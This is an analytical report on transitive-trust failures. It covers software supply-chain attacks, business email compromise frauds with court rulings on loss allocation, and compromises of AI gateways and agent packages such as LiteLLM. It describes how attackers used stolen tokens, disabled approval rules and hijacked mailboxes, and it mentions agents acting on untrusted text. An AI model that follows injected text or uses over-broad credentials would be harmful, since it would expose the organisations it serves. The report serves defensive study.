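In the attack on 3CX, the hackers used trusted code to get an employee's credentials, used those credentials to reach the build servers, and used the servers to produce more trusted code. Each step took human time and planning.

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, automated the cycle. Npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, which are reusable pieces of code. A typical project relies on hundreds of packages written by people its developers have never met. The volunteers and companies that maintain packages can publish new versions with a token, often one stored on their own computers.

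When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it used the token to release new versions of the developer's other packages with the worm inside. Anyone who then installed one of those versions could also be infected. The worm also copied the credentials it found into public online folders. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 compromised packages.

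The registry checked only that the publisher held a valid token, which was true every time. People installing the packages relied on a familiar name and a maintainer with a good record. The maintainers had done nothing dishonest, and most didn't know about the new versions.

Growth of this kind depends on how many victims can pass the infection on. Most developers who install a package don't publish any, so the worm could steal their secrets but not spread through them. A maintainer of 40 popular packages could pass it to thousands of others. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, the average number of onward infections mattered less than the few people who each caused very many. In a network of agents, orchestrators that serve many other agents would be similarly important, and a worm would spread fastest through agents that both read other agents' output and have permission to publish.

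Npm has since removed one of the conditions the worm relied on. SecurityWeek reports that installing a package will no longer run scripts from its dependencies unless the developer explicitly allows them.

### The five questions in each case

| Case | What the receiver accepted | What it checked | Whose authority the harm used | Hops from entry to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | An update as SolarWinds' own work | The signature, which was valid | Orion's, inside each customer's network | One |
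| 3CX | A retired trading program, then 3CX's own app | The signatures, both valid | The employee's at 3CX, then the app's on customers' computers | Two |
| Salesloft Drift | Requests that seemed to come from Drift | The token, which was valid | Each customer's, through its grant to Drift | One, or more where stolen data held further credentials |
| Shai-Hulud | New versions of familiar packages | The maintainer's token, which was valid | Each maintainer's in turn | One more for each maintainer infected |
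| ConnectWise | A sign-in that seemed to come from the backup service | The credential, which was valid | Each client's, through its approval of the application | One to the client's data, more where the intruder added other access |

Every check in the third column worked correctly and passed. Each confirmed that a file or request carried the right signature or credential. The receivers needed to know whether the supplier had meant to send it, which no signature or token can establish. The invoice example has the same gap, since the bank checks a token that does belong to the payment agent.

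The ConnectWise credential opened each client's tenant directly, so the technical chain had one hop. But the chain of trust had two, because many clients had chosen only their service provider, and the provider had chosen ConnectWise. A client could have approved the application on its provider's advice and forgotten about it. A rule that limited only the number of technical hops would have allowed this attack.

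The ConnectWise case also shows how a one-hop attack can grow. In one tenant, at 03:44 UTC on 15 October, another ConnectWise application gave itself the highest administrator role. Within about five minutes, it added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two more trusted applications. One was a service provider's management tool, which may have access to the provider's other clients, and the other belonged to Huntress. Huntress hasn't established that the same attacker was responsible, because this activity took place about two and a half hours before the first sign-ins from the hosting company's address and its logs contain no address.

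Zorz reports that Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 other organisations. In those cases, the software's signature matched ConnectWise's usual one, so this was probably the company's own automation working normally, although ConnectWise hasn't confirmed it. When a supplier routinely expands its own permissions, an attacker who does the same is hard to notice. People monitoring agents could face the same difficulty if the agents request more permissions as a task develops.

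### Detection and revocation

| Case | Time from first harm to discovery | What stopped the attack | What that did not undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About nine months | Removing the tampered update | Access the intruders had set up inside customers' networks |
| 3CX | About 17 months for X_Trader, under a month for 3CX's app | Removing the tampered programs | Theft of credentials and browser data |
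| Salesloft Drift | 11 days | Revoking all of Drift's Salesforce tokens | Copies of customers' data, and any passwords in it |
| Shai-Hulud | About a day | Removing infected versions from npm | Exposure of secrets in public folders |
| ConnectWise | The same day, by the company's account | Disabling seven application identities and revoking certificates | Credentials and roles added inside clients' tenants |

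Customers discovered both attacks on signed updates through checks that didn't depend on the supplier. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found the backdoor while investigating a theft from its own network. 3CX's customers complained that their security products were raising warnings about its app. The warnings were based on the app's behavior, so its valid signature didn't prevent them.

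Nobody discovered the tampering with X_Trader until investigators traced the 3CX breach back to it. In February 2022, Google researchers found that North Korean hackers had planted malicious code on Trading Technologies' website, but the researchers evidently didn't realise that the site was also offering the tampered program for download. If the 3CX breach had not been detected, the X_Trader compromise might have stayed hidden for much longer.

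The ConnectWise attack shows that early detection may not be enough. ConnectWise says it identified the issue on 14 October, according to *ConnectWise Suspends Cloud Backup After Attackers Compromise Microsoft 365 Tenants* (The Hacker News, 2026), and *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) gives the same date. The escalation at 03:44 UTC was late on the evening of 14 October at the company's Florida headquarters, so ConnectWise may have noticed that or something earlier. The main sweep began after 2 a.m. on 15 October in Florida. The company therefore knew of a problem before most of the known sign-ins, but it did not disable the application identities until 07:00 UTC on 17 October, almost 49 hours after the start of the sweep, which lasted two hours and 21 minutes.

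ConnectWise's technology chief, David Raissipour, argues in Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026) that people reading logs can't keep up with attackers who use AI. The sweep was too fast for human log readers, but the two-day delay came after detection, so reading logs faster would not have shortened it.

Revoking credentials usually prevents further theft. Google saw no further Salesforce thefts after Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August 2025. The difficulty was knowing which credentials to revoke. Salesloft first believed that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. They then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.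 Someone with a full list of Drift's tokens could have revoked all of them on 20 August, eight days earlier.

Access can also outlast the credential that provided it. After ConnectWise disabled the backup application, tokens that Microsoft had already issued could stay valid for up to 90 minutes. The credentials added in the tenant that Huntress examined would have worked until 2028 unless someone found and removed them. ConnectWise warned its customers that disabling the connections "does not reverse changes previously made inside a tenant", so each client or its provider had to look for those changes. Similarly, every company in the Drift case had to search its own exported records for passwords and change any it found.

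A supplier also has to weigh how revocation will affect honest customers. More than 2,300 of ConnectWise's partners were without the backup service from 17 October to 28 October. In the meantime, scheduled backups stopped and customers couldn't restore files from their archives. Part of the delay came from Microsoft, which wanted proof that ConnectWise owned a service once registered under another company's name. Partners then had to approve the application again in each tenant. Raissipour put this at 5 to 10 minutes per tenant in Burke's *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (2026), which comes to about 17 to 33 hours for a provider with 200 clients. ConnectWise could block the attacker in every tenant at once only by shutting down the service for everyone. Separate credentials for each client would have let it cut off some tenants and keep others running,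 at least while it could tell which ones the attacker had reached.

Revoking trust in code is slower and less complete. A program that has already run may have copied files or installed something else, and revoking its certificate doesn't remove the program from anyone's computer. Suppliers don't always revoke the certificate, either. When Zero Day published its account in April 2023, the certificate used to sign the tampered X_Trader had expired, but Trading Technologies still hadn't revoked it. Npm could delete the infected packages from its registry, but strangers could keep copies of the secrets the worm had published. A second version of Shai-Hulud infected hundreds more packages in November 2025, before npm had finished withdrawing an older type of long-lived token.

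Some companies couldn't tell at first whether they were exposed. In Burke's *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (2026), the co-founder of a service provider near New York recalls that his firm had used the backup product on a couple of past projects. He assumed the worst, and his team needed several hours to establish that neither the firm nor its customers were affected. They learned from Huntress that one customer had a related product, which was already disabled. An organisation with a current list of its approved applications could have answered the question in minutes.

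### Limits of incident reports as evidence

Incident reports are good evidence that a type of attack is possible and of how it unfolded, but poor evidence of how often it happens. To estimate the chance that a supplier's stored tokens will be stolen in a given year, we would need to know how many suppliers hold such tokens and how many of them had no theft that year, which incident reports don't cover. These five cases therefore don't provide a measured figure to replace the illustrative 2% in the earlier calculations.

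The 3CX incident comes closest to allowing an estimate of how often one compromise leads to another. Of the 97 people known to have downloaded the tampered X_Trader, one led the hackers to another software company. The security firm Symantec found the program at four more organisations, two in energy and two in financial trading, but didn't know whether the hackers had done anything there. One in 97 is not a reliable estimate of how often such downloads lead to a second compromise, because nobody has described what happened on most of the other computers, and the hackers may have ignored victims who didn't interest them.

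Public reports describe far more defences that failed than defences that worked, because companies seldom report failed attacks. One exception came in September 2025, when Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, reported that someone had tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from a list of approved addresses. This is useful evidence that a simple check can stop a stolen bearer token. But Okta had a good reason to publicise its success, and most firms with similar settings would have had nothing to announce.

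Other attacks succeed without anyone noticing. The route the ConnectWise attacker used to read a Microsoft 365 tenant's directory leaves no audit trail, so Huntress could confirm that the attacker had obtained tokens but couldn't rule out that data was taken. Trading Technologies had switched off the systems that ran X_Trader in 2020 and struggled to reconstruct what had happened on them. ConnectWise, by design, can't see into its customers' tenants. It said that its own monitoring showed no further successful activity, but acknowledged that this didn't establish what had happened to customers.

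Comparing numbers of reports can be badly misleading when some kinds of attack are easier to notice than others. Suppose defenders notice 80% of bulk thefts and 10% of quiet attacks on a single target. Eight reports of bulk theft and one of a quiet attack would then be consistent with ten attacks of each kind. Four of the five attacks discussed here affected hundreds of organisations or more, and SolarWinds was discovered only because the intruders stole from a company that investigates intrusions.

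Counts of affected organisations vary by source. For ConnectWise, Huntress raised its count from 162 tenants to 173 in a day, including only those it could observe. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gave that larger figure in November. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 counts tenants where the agents attempted to sign in, and that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many they compromised. In the Drift case, Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Companies that sell security monitoring benefit from large counts, and companies whose customers lost data benefit from small ones, so neither figure should be taken as neutral.

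Discovery times fell from nine months at SolarWinds to a single day at ConnectWise, but it is too early to conclude that detection is improving rapidly. The three most recent cases were all bulk attacks, which are easier to notice than patient ones, and slower intrusions from the same period may still be undiscovered. An intrusion that began in October 2026 and took as long to discover as the one at Trading Technologies would not be found until March 2028.

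## Fraud cases and loss figures for business email compromise

Business email compromise (BEC) leaves better records than most intrusions because an unpaid supplier eventually asks for its money, while a supplier breach can stay hidden for years. Victims report their losses to the FBI, and banks report suspicious payments to the US Treasury. The two deceived firms sometimes sue each other, and their employees then have to testify about what they saw and checked.

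### Three kinds of false correspondent

Fraudsters impersonating executives exploit employees' readiness to obey. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated frauds against public companies in 2018 and found that people posing as chief executives had told mid-level finance staff to work with a supposed outside lawyer on large foreign transfers. National Law Review reports that the messages stressed secrecy and urgency. The SEC called these "not sophisticated frauds" because they required only a false email address.

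A fraudster who imitates a supplier exploits a real debt. The company is expecting an invoice, so a request to pay one seems normal even if the sender's address is slightly wrong.

In the third method, the fraudster takes over the supplier's real mailbox and can then read about actual orders and reply in the existing thread from the supplier's own address. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Issues Report on Cyber Fraud Against Public Companies* notes that these frauds had fewer warning signs, and that several victims learned of them only when their vendors asked about unpaid invoices.

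Fraudsters seem to have moved from impersonating executives to impersonating suppliers. *Financial Trend Analysis* (2019), by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, examined a sample of incidents. The share in which fraudsters impersonated an executive fell from 33% in 2017 to 12% in 2018, while the share in which they used false vendor or client invoices rose from 30% to 39%. But in another 20% of the 2018 incidents they impersonated an outside party, a category FinCEN had not measured in 2017, so part of the change may come from how it sorted the cases.

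The hijacked mailbox is a clear failure of transitive trust. The payer trusts the supplier, but the authenticity of the supplier's messages depends on an employee's password and an email provider the payer may never have heard of. Anyone who gets into the mailbox can write as the supplier. Checking the address doesn't help, because the message comes from the supplier's account. In Christianson's terms, the payer may be right to believe whatever the supplier says about its own bank details, but is wrong to believe that the supplier sent the message.

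### What the FBI figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses from business email compromise (BEC) were $3.05 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud at $8.65 billion. BEC accounted for about 2.5% of all complaints but nearly 15% of reported losses.

| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
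|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Many accounts pair the 2025 loss with 21,442 complaints, which is the 2024 count. This error obscures that complaints rose by almost 16% in 2025 and the average loss fell.

These totals leave out victims who didn't file a complaint, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that their number is unknown. More complaints could therefore mean more fraud or just more reporting. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so some losses may appear under another heading, since a hijacked mailbox could count as phishing or a data breach. Other losses may be counted twice. When a buyer pays a thief instead of a seller, both firms may report the loss, and the FBI removes duplicates only as far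 as it can.

The FBI doesn't report losses separately for the three forms of BEC, so nobody can tell from its figures how much of the $3.05 billion went to fraudsters who wrote from a supplier's real mailbox. This is the biggest gap in the data for understanding transitive trust.

The figures are also weak evidence about AI. Only 135 of the BEC complaints, with losses of $30 million, mentioned it, and victims usually cannot tell whether a language model wrote a well-written email.

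Banks sent FinCEN more than 1,100 reports of BEC a month in 2018, up from nearly 500 in 2016. The reports described attempted thefts totaling an average of $301 million a month, or about $3.6 billion a year. That is more than victims told the FBI they had lost in 2025, but the bank figure includes failed attempts.

### The invoices that Google and Facebook paid

From about 2013 to 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from two American internet companies by impersonating one of their suppliers. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how he registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. The two internet companies then received emails, seemingly from the manufacturer's staff, with instructions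 to pay what they owed into those accounts.

Prosecutors didn't name the victims. Fortune (2017) identified them as Facebook and Google, and both confirmed it. Fortune also identified the manufacturer as Quanta, which sold servers to both companies.

Much of what an accounts department might check was in order. The companies owed the money, and the name on the receiving account matched the supplier's. But companies in different countries can share a name, so the match didn't show who owned the account. Banks might have questioned such large transfers, but they received forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain them, some with false stamps bearing the victims' names.

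Rimasauskas quickly moved the money to accounts in several other countries, including Slovakia, Hungary and Hong Kong. Facebook told Fortune that it had soon recovered most of its money. In December 2019 a judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

### The hijacked mailbox at a car dealership

Unlike Rimasauskas, who needed a false company and false addresses, the thief who defrauded Don Hinds Ford, an Indiana dealership, needed only access to one employee's mailbox at the firm the dealership was buying from. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford*, Judge Siler (2018) reconstructs the fraud from both firms' emails and testimony.

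Beau Townsend Ford, in Ohio, had 75 surplus Ford Explorers to sell. On 25 September its sales manager, Jeff Columbro, agreed to sell 20 of them to John Colglazier of Don Hinds, whom he knew from earlier trades. A hacker had been in Columbro's email account since at least 3 August, but didn't intervene until the two men discussed payment. Colglazier offered to pay by cheque, as Don Hinds usually had. The hacker replied from Columbro's address, asking instead for a wire transfer to an account in Texas in the name of a logistics company. Colglazier didn't find this odd for such a large deal.

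The hacker also diverted Don Hinds's emails and let Columbro see only those that wouldn't alert him. Columbro kept sending real invoices, so genuine and false messages alternated in what looked like one conversation.

The price was $736,225. Don Hinds's bank had a daily limit, so the office manager had to pay in three instalments, starting on 5 October. She emailed Columbro a confirmation for each payment and each time received a reply from his address that the money had arrived. Don Hinds's drivers collected the cars that week. On 13 October Columbro phoned Colglazier to ask when he could expect a cheque.

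The hacker didn't need access to any system at Don Hinds. The office manager had legitimate authority over the company's bank account and used it for the hacker, much as Hardy's compiler used its licence for a customer. The false details made three hops, from the mailbox to Colglazier, from him to the office manager, and from her to the bank. The false account number in the invoice example also made three hops.

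Beau Townsend was also slow to find everything the hacker had changed. On 9 October another dealership asked about suspicious payment instructions, and Columbro changed his password. Nobody examined the mailbox's settings until 13 October, when the firm's IT manager found the diversions. As in the ConnectWise case, replacing the credential didn't undo the hacker's changes.

### Calling back on a known number

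Bill Estes Ford had agreed to buy six Explorers for about $220,000. Its staff became suspicious of the wiring instructions and asked Beau Townsend about them, and Columbro said he hadn't sent any.

Calling back works because the payer checks the new payment details without relying on email. The payer phones the supplier on a number it already had, so a fraudster would have to control the supplier's phone as well as its email to defeat the check.

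The closest thing to a comparison is a case in which two firms received similar false emails. In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC*, Judge Bush (2025) describes how Schultz and Smyrna regularly bought from each other and paid by cheque. In May 2022 Schultz's bookkeeper received an email from a real Smyrna address asking her to send payments to a new payee in Florida. She phoned Smyrna, which told her the email was fake. In July Smyrna received a similar email from Schultz's real address. Nobody at Smyrna phoned Schultz, and by December Smyrna had posted two cheques worth $267,658.50 to Florida.

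This is good evidence that a phone call can stop the fraud, but it doesn't show how often one does, because courts mostly hear about cases where the payment went through. The two successful calls are on record only because a similar fraud worked on someone else.

A callback can also fail. *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer* (Proskauer, 2025) describes a case in which the payer's lawyers spoke to someone by phone before sending a settlement payment. That person was the fraudster's associate, posing as head of finance at the other side's law firm. The payer therefore has to take the phone number from its own records, not from the message it is checking.

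A phone call that exposes a fake email protects only the caller unless someone passes on the warning. After the bookkeeper's call in May, neither Schultz nor Smyrna did anything further, and Smyrna fell for a similar message two months later. Siler recounts another case, *Bile v. RREMC*, in which a lawyer received a false request to send his client's settlement to a London bank. He phoned the client, learned that the email was fake and deleted it. Two days later the other side's law firm received a similar request from the lawyer's address and sent $63,000 to London.

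### Second approvers and delays

Dual approval, which requires two people to agree to a payment, should work best against fraudsters who impersonate executives, because a fraudster who frightens one employee into secrecy still has to get past the second. It is weaker when both people rely on the same email. In *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners v. Ohio Valley Trackwork*, an office administrator collected the wiring instructions and one of the company's owners made the transfer. Neither phoned the supplier. The owner later testified that the emails had looked legitimate because they came from the supplier's exact address. The instructions also passed through two people at Don Hinds.

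A second approver adds little protection if an attacker can deceive both approvers through one compromised mailbox, as with the shared tool in the earlier calculation. A signed payment mandate, one of the designs proposed for agents, could prove that the finance manager approved a payment, but the manager might still have approved a false account number.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for independent evidence. The daily limit at Don Hinds's bank spread the payments over three days, which gave the office manager two chances to stop paying. She sent Columbro a confirmation of each instalment, but by email, so the hacker could answer. Smyrna had almost three months between the false request and its first cheque, but nobody phoned to check the request.

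Banks can sometimes make better use of a delay because they can see where money is going. In March 2025 the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account that had received money from a false email about a property sale in Missouri. The account's owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, and the sending bank recalled the wire. The receiving bank already had a reason to suspect the account, so it did not have to judge whether the email behind the Oregon wire was genuine.

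Financial institutions probably stop few business email compromise (BEC) incidents. FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analysis* of property-related BEC in 2020 and 2021 found that they blocked or declined about 12% of the incidents.

Speed matters after a payment has gone out. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze money in 3,900 fraud cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. That figure isn't a recovery rate for BEC, because the cases included other kinds of fraud, they were a tiny fraction of the million complaints the FBI received that year, and frozen money doesn't always get back to its owner.

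### How US courts have divided the loss

If the thief has disappeared with the money, one of two deceived firms has to bear the loss. The supplier has delivered goods without being paid, and the customer has paid the full amount to the wrong account. Making the customer pay again seems harsh if the thief got in through the supplier's mailbox, but excusing the customer is harsh on the supplier if the customer ignored obvious warning signs.

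Most courts that have considered who should bear the loss borrow a rule for cheques from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted in various forms. Under this rule, which FinTech Weekly's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* calls the imposter rule, the loss falls on whichever party was in the best position to prevent the fraud by taking reasonable care. Courts have disagreed about which party that is, even on similar facts.

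| Case | Amount | Conduct at issue | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Arrow Truck Sales* (Florida, 2015) | $570,000 | Buyer received conflicting bank details and didn't confirm them | Payer |
| *Bile* (Virginia, 2016) | $63,000 | Payee's lawyer knew of an earlier attempt and gave no warning | Payee |
| *Beau Townsend* (Ohio, 2018) | $736,225 | Seller's mailbox let the hacker in, and buyer didn't confirm the account | Undecided on appeal, which required a trial |
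| *Thomas* (California, 2025) | $475,000 | Payer's lawyers missed a false email address | Payer |
| *Schultz* (Michigan, 2025) | $267,659 | Payer didn't phone about a new payee in another state | Payer |
| *Yangtze* (Ohio, 2026) | $40,000 | Payer didn't phone about an account in a stranger's name | Appeal court overturned a ruling for the payer |

The payer usually loses, partly because its failure to check is easier to prove than a security failure by the payee. In *Schultz*, each firm said the other had been hacked, and the trial judge couldn't tell which was right. He found that Schultz had unwisely run its business from a Yahoo account with shared passwords, but Smyrna couldn't show that this had let the fraudster in. Everyone agreed, however, that nobody had phoned to check. The appeal court left Smyrna with the entire loss.

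Hess (2026), in *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc*, took a similar view for an Ohio appeal court. This fraud was harder to spot than most because the supplier's owner really had asked the customer to cancel a cheque and pay electronically. When the customer asked for bank details, false ones came back from the owner's email address. The trial judge thought the supplier was responsible, since the emails came from its account and several people had access to it. Hess disagreed, reasoning that even if lax security had created the opportunity, the customer could have prevented the loss by phoning when it saw that the bank account was in New Mexico, far from the supplier in Maryland, and belonged to someone it had never dealt with.

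Hess stopped short of adopting the imposter rule for Ohio, because neither side had challenged it. Brandon Abshier, a lawyer who analysed the ruling, thinks Ohio courts may adopt a similar rule and may focus less on how the fraud happened than on who could have stopped it. Texas already has a related rule. According to Andrews Myers' *Wire Fraud in Commercial Payments*, an appeal court in Houston held that the loss falls on whichever party is "most at fault".

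Siler's approach in *Beau Townsend* is more favourable to payers. He would have a trial court compare both firms' carelessness and divide the loss accordingly. He also considers a rule from agency law that may make a firm liable for an impostor if its own carelessness made the impostor look like its representative. His example is a 1945 case in which the owner of a car park closed it for the day without securing it properly. A 17-year-old posed as the attendant, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. The court held that the owner could be liable if the customer had been reasonably careful. By analogy, a supplier that doesn't secure its mailbox could be liable for emails that intruders send from it, although Siler notes that courts haven't applied the rule consistently in later Ohio cases.

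The same reasoning would probably count against a company whose agents pay invoices with no callback. The assistant in the invoice example accepted a new account number without checking it, as the payers in *Schultz* and *Yangtze* did. The company chose to let its agent pay without a phone call, which would probably weaken a defense that the agent had no way to make one.

Some firms split the loss between themselves. American Tooling Center, a manufacturer, made several payments to an impostor it believed was its supplier, YiFeng. It then paid the real YiFeng about half of what it owed, with the rest dependent on its insurance claim, according to Justia's *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty & Surety Co* (2018). The insurer refused to pay, but a federal appeals court ruled that the policy's computer fraud clause covered the loss.

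## Incident reports on compromised AI packages, skills and services

The supplier breaches and payment frauds described so far would have worked without AI agents. Attackers have also compromised components made for agents, including the packages developers use to build them, the tools and instruction files they load, and the services that run their models. Many agents share each of these components, so one compromise can reach otherwise unconnected companies.

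Most of these attacks were ordinary software compromises of AI tools. Attackers hid malicious code in a program or broke into a server, without needing to fool a language model. In a few cases, the agent itself read untrusted text and acted on it. The usual software defenses, such as fixed versions and narrower credentials, help a great deal against the first kind of attack but much less against the second.

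### What a model gateway holds

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's software and its language model providers. The software sends every request in one format, and the gateway translates it for any of more than 100 models. To do this, the gateway needs the company's key for each provider. LiteLLM now offers a single control plane for models, agents and MCP tools, so the same gateway may also manage access to agents and tools.

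Suppose a company runs 30 agents that each use five model providers. Without a gateway, every agent holds five provider keys. With a gateway, each agent holds only a gateway key, and the gateway holds the five provider keys. An attacker who breaks into one agent then gets its gateway key instead of the provider keys, and an administrator can cut that agent off without disturbing the other 29. But an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all five provider keys and can read what all 30 agents send. The shared email tool in the earlier calculation involved the same tradeoff, with fewer but more serious incidents.

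Secrets can leak from a gateway without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a logging fault that affected some customers' custom filters. The fault could copy keys in plain text into records that administrators and monitoring staff could read.

### The poisoned security scanner

Six days after that report, LiteLLM had a much bigger problem, which began with Trivy, a security tool made by Aqua Security. Trivy scans software for known weaknesses, and thousands of projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad access to the systems it scans, including their settings and memory, so a compromised scanner can read passwords and other secrets using the permissions it already has.

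In late February an intruder exploited a badly configured workflow at Trivy and stole an access token from one of its automated accounts. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing credentials. SOCRadar traces everything that followed to one credential that Aqua replaced but did not fully revoke. The criminal group TeamPCP put malicious code in Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system ran it, which let the group publish under LiteLLM's name.

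LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes two malicious releases that appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The attackers seem to have uploaded them directly, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The releases collected credentials from the machines that installed them. PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

Forty minutes was long enough because many installations are automatic. A build system that requests "LiteLLM" without specifying a version installs the newest one, often without human supervision. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, was safe because its developers had specified the exact version of every package in it.

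Some victims may have installed LiteLLM without choosing it. Agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools can depend on it, so installing one of them during the 40 minutes could also install the compromised release. The compromise would then have reached the company in three hops, from Trivy to LiteLLM, then to the framework or tool, and then to the company.

The reach of this attack is uncertain. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* cites a figure of more than 2,500 organisations from the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock. This counts every organisation whose credentials appeared in the stolen data, whether or not anyone later broke into it. Both firms offer tools for checking whether a company is affected, so they have some interest in a large number. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*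 notes that research groups' estimates vary considerably.

TechRadar gives a second figure of 434,000 automated build pipelines, but SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as files from such pipelines. The figure averages about 170 for each of the 2,500 organisations, and one pipeline can produce many files, so it is a poor guide to the number of victims.

Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, found better evidence of lasting harm when he tested some of the stolen keys. Nearly five months after the attack, some still worked, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them. Issuing a new key doesn't disable the old one, and Aqua seems to have had the same problem in March.

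### An unrevoked master key

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October 2026, the new process built, signed and published a malicious release.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this second compromise to 27 May, when someone at the company mistakenly put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's software. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key.

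An intruder used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held a GitHub OAuth token so that the agents could submit their proposals. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and nobody had narrowed its scope, so it gave the intruder an owner's control over every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having already passed the second login check, so it didn't require another check before sensitive changes.

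The developers had given an experimental agent system far more authority than its work required. The agents only needed permission to propose changes, which a person could then accept or reject. If their token had been attenuated to that permission, the intruder who stole it would still have needed somebody at LiteLLM to approve the malicious code. This excess authority is the part of the incident most specific to agents, although nobody had to mislead an agent to exploit it.

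The intruder then stole tokens from two engineers who could approve releases. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the theft took about a minute, and the intruder deleted the traces minutes later. Nothing more was visible in the release system for eleven days.

One safeguard, a rule that let only a few people approve changes, held for a while. It blocked the intruder's attempt to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository. The intruder then used the owner's token to switch off the rule.

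A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account to approve it. That account worked only from a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier the same week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The intruder used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

As in the invoice frauds, the second approval added no protection, because one attacker could supply both approvals. Jensen and Wang concede that the stricter rule might not have protected them, since an owner could have removed it. They think the intruder used separate identities to attract less attention.

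The release went out at about 11:40 UTC. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06. LiteLLM's staff became aware of the problem shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze the release at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Using the official image had protected customers in the March attack, but it did not protect them this time because the image itself was compromised.

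Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites a count of about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. The number of victims may be lower, since one company's build system may download the same package many times. About four and a half hours after the release appeared, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. When Martin wrote, five days after the release, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

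Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. LiteLLM has not identified the October intruder.

In November LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key, so there is no longer a signing key to steal. The October intruder didn't need to steal one because the company's own release system signed the malicious version, just as SolarWinds' release system had signed the tampered Orion update.

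### Two bad releases of Microsoft's agent-framework

Less than a month later, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building agents. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), the first appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November and the second 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:30. They stole credentials, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated build systems.

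The project's public code repository had no matching release and didn't contain the malicious code. The first version also lacked a companion file that genuine releases include. Read infers that someone may have built it elsewhere and uploaded it straight to PyPI, as happened to LiteLLM in March. Earlier in the year, an attacker had used a stolen PyPI token to hijack another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read has found no link between the two incidents.

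KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted on 22 November that Microsoft hadn't explained what happened. So the third of the five questions, whose permission the attacker used to publish, remains unanswered.

The damage was probably much smaller than at LiteLLM. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, which at an even rate would be around 220 in the 55 minutes the bad versions were available. The thief also sent the stolen data to a free public service that accepts at most 100 messages, and Wiz confirmed that the service captured no more than 50. Each message could still contain several working credentials.

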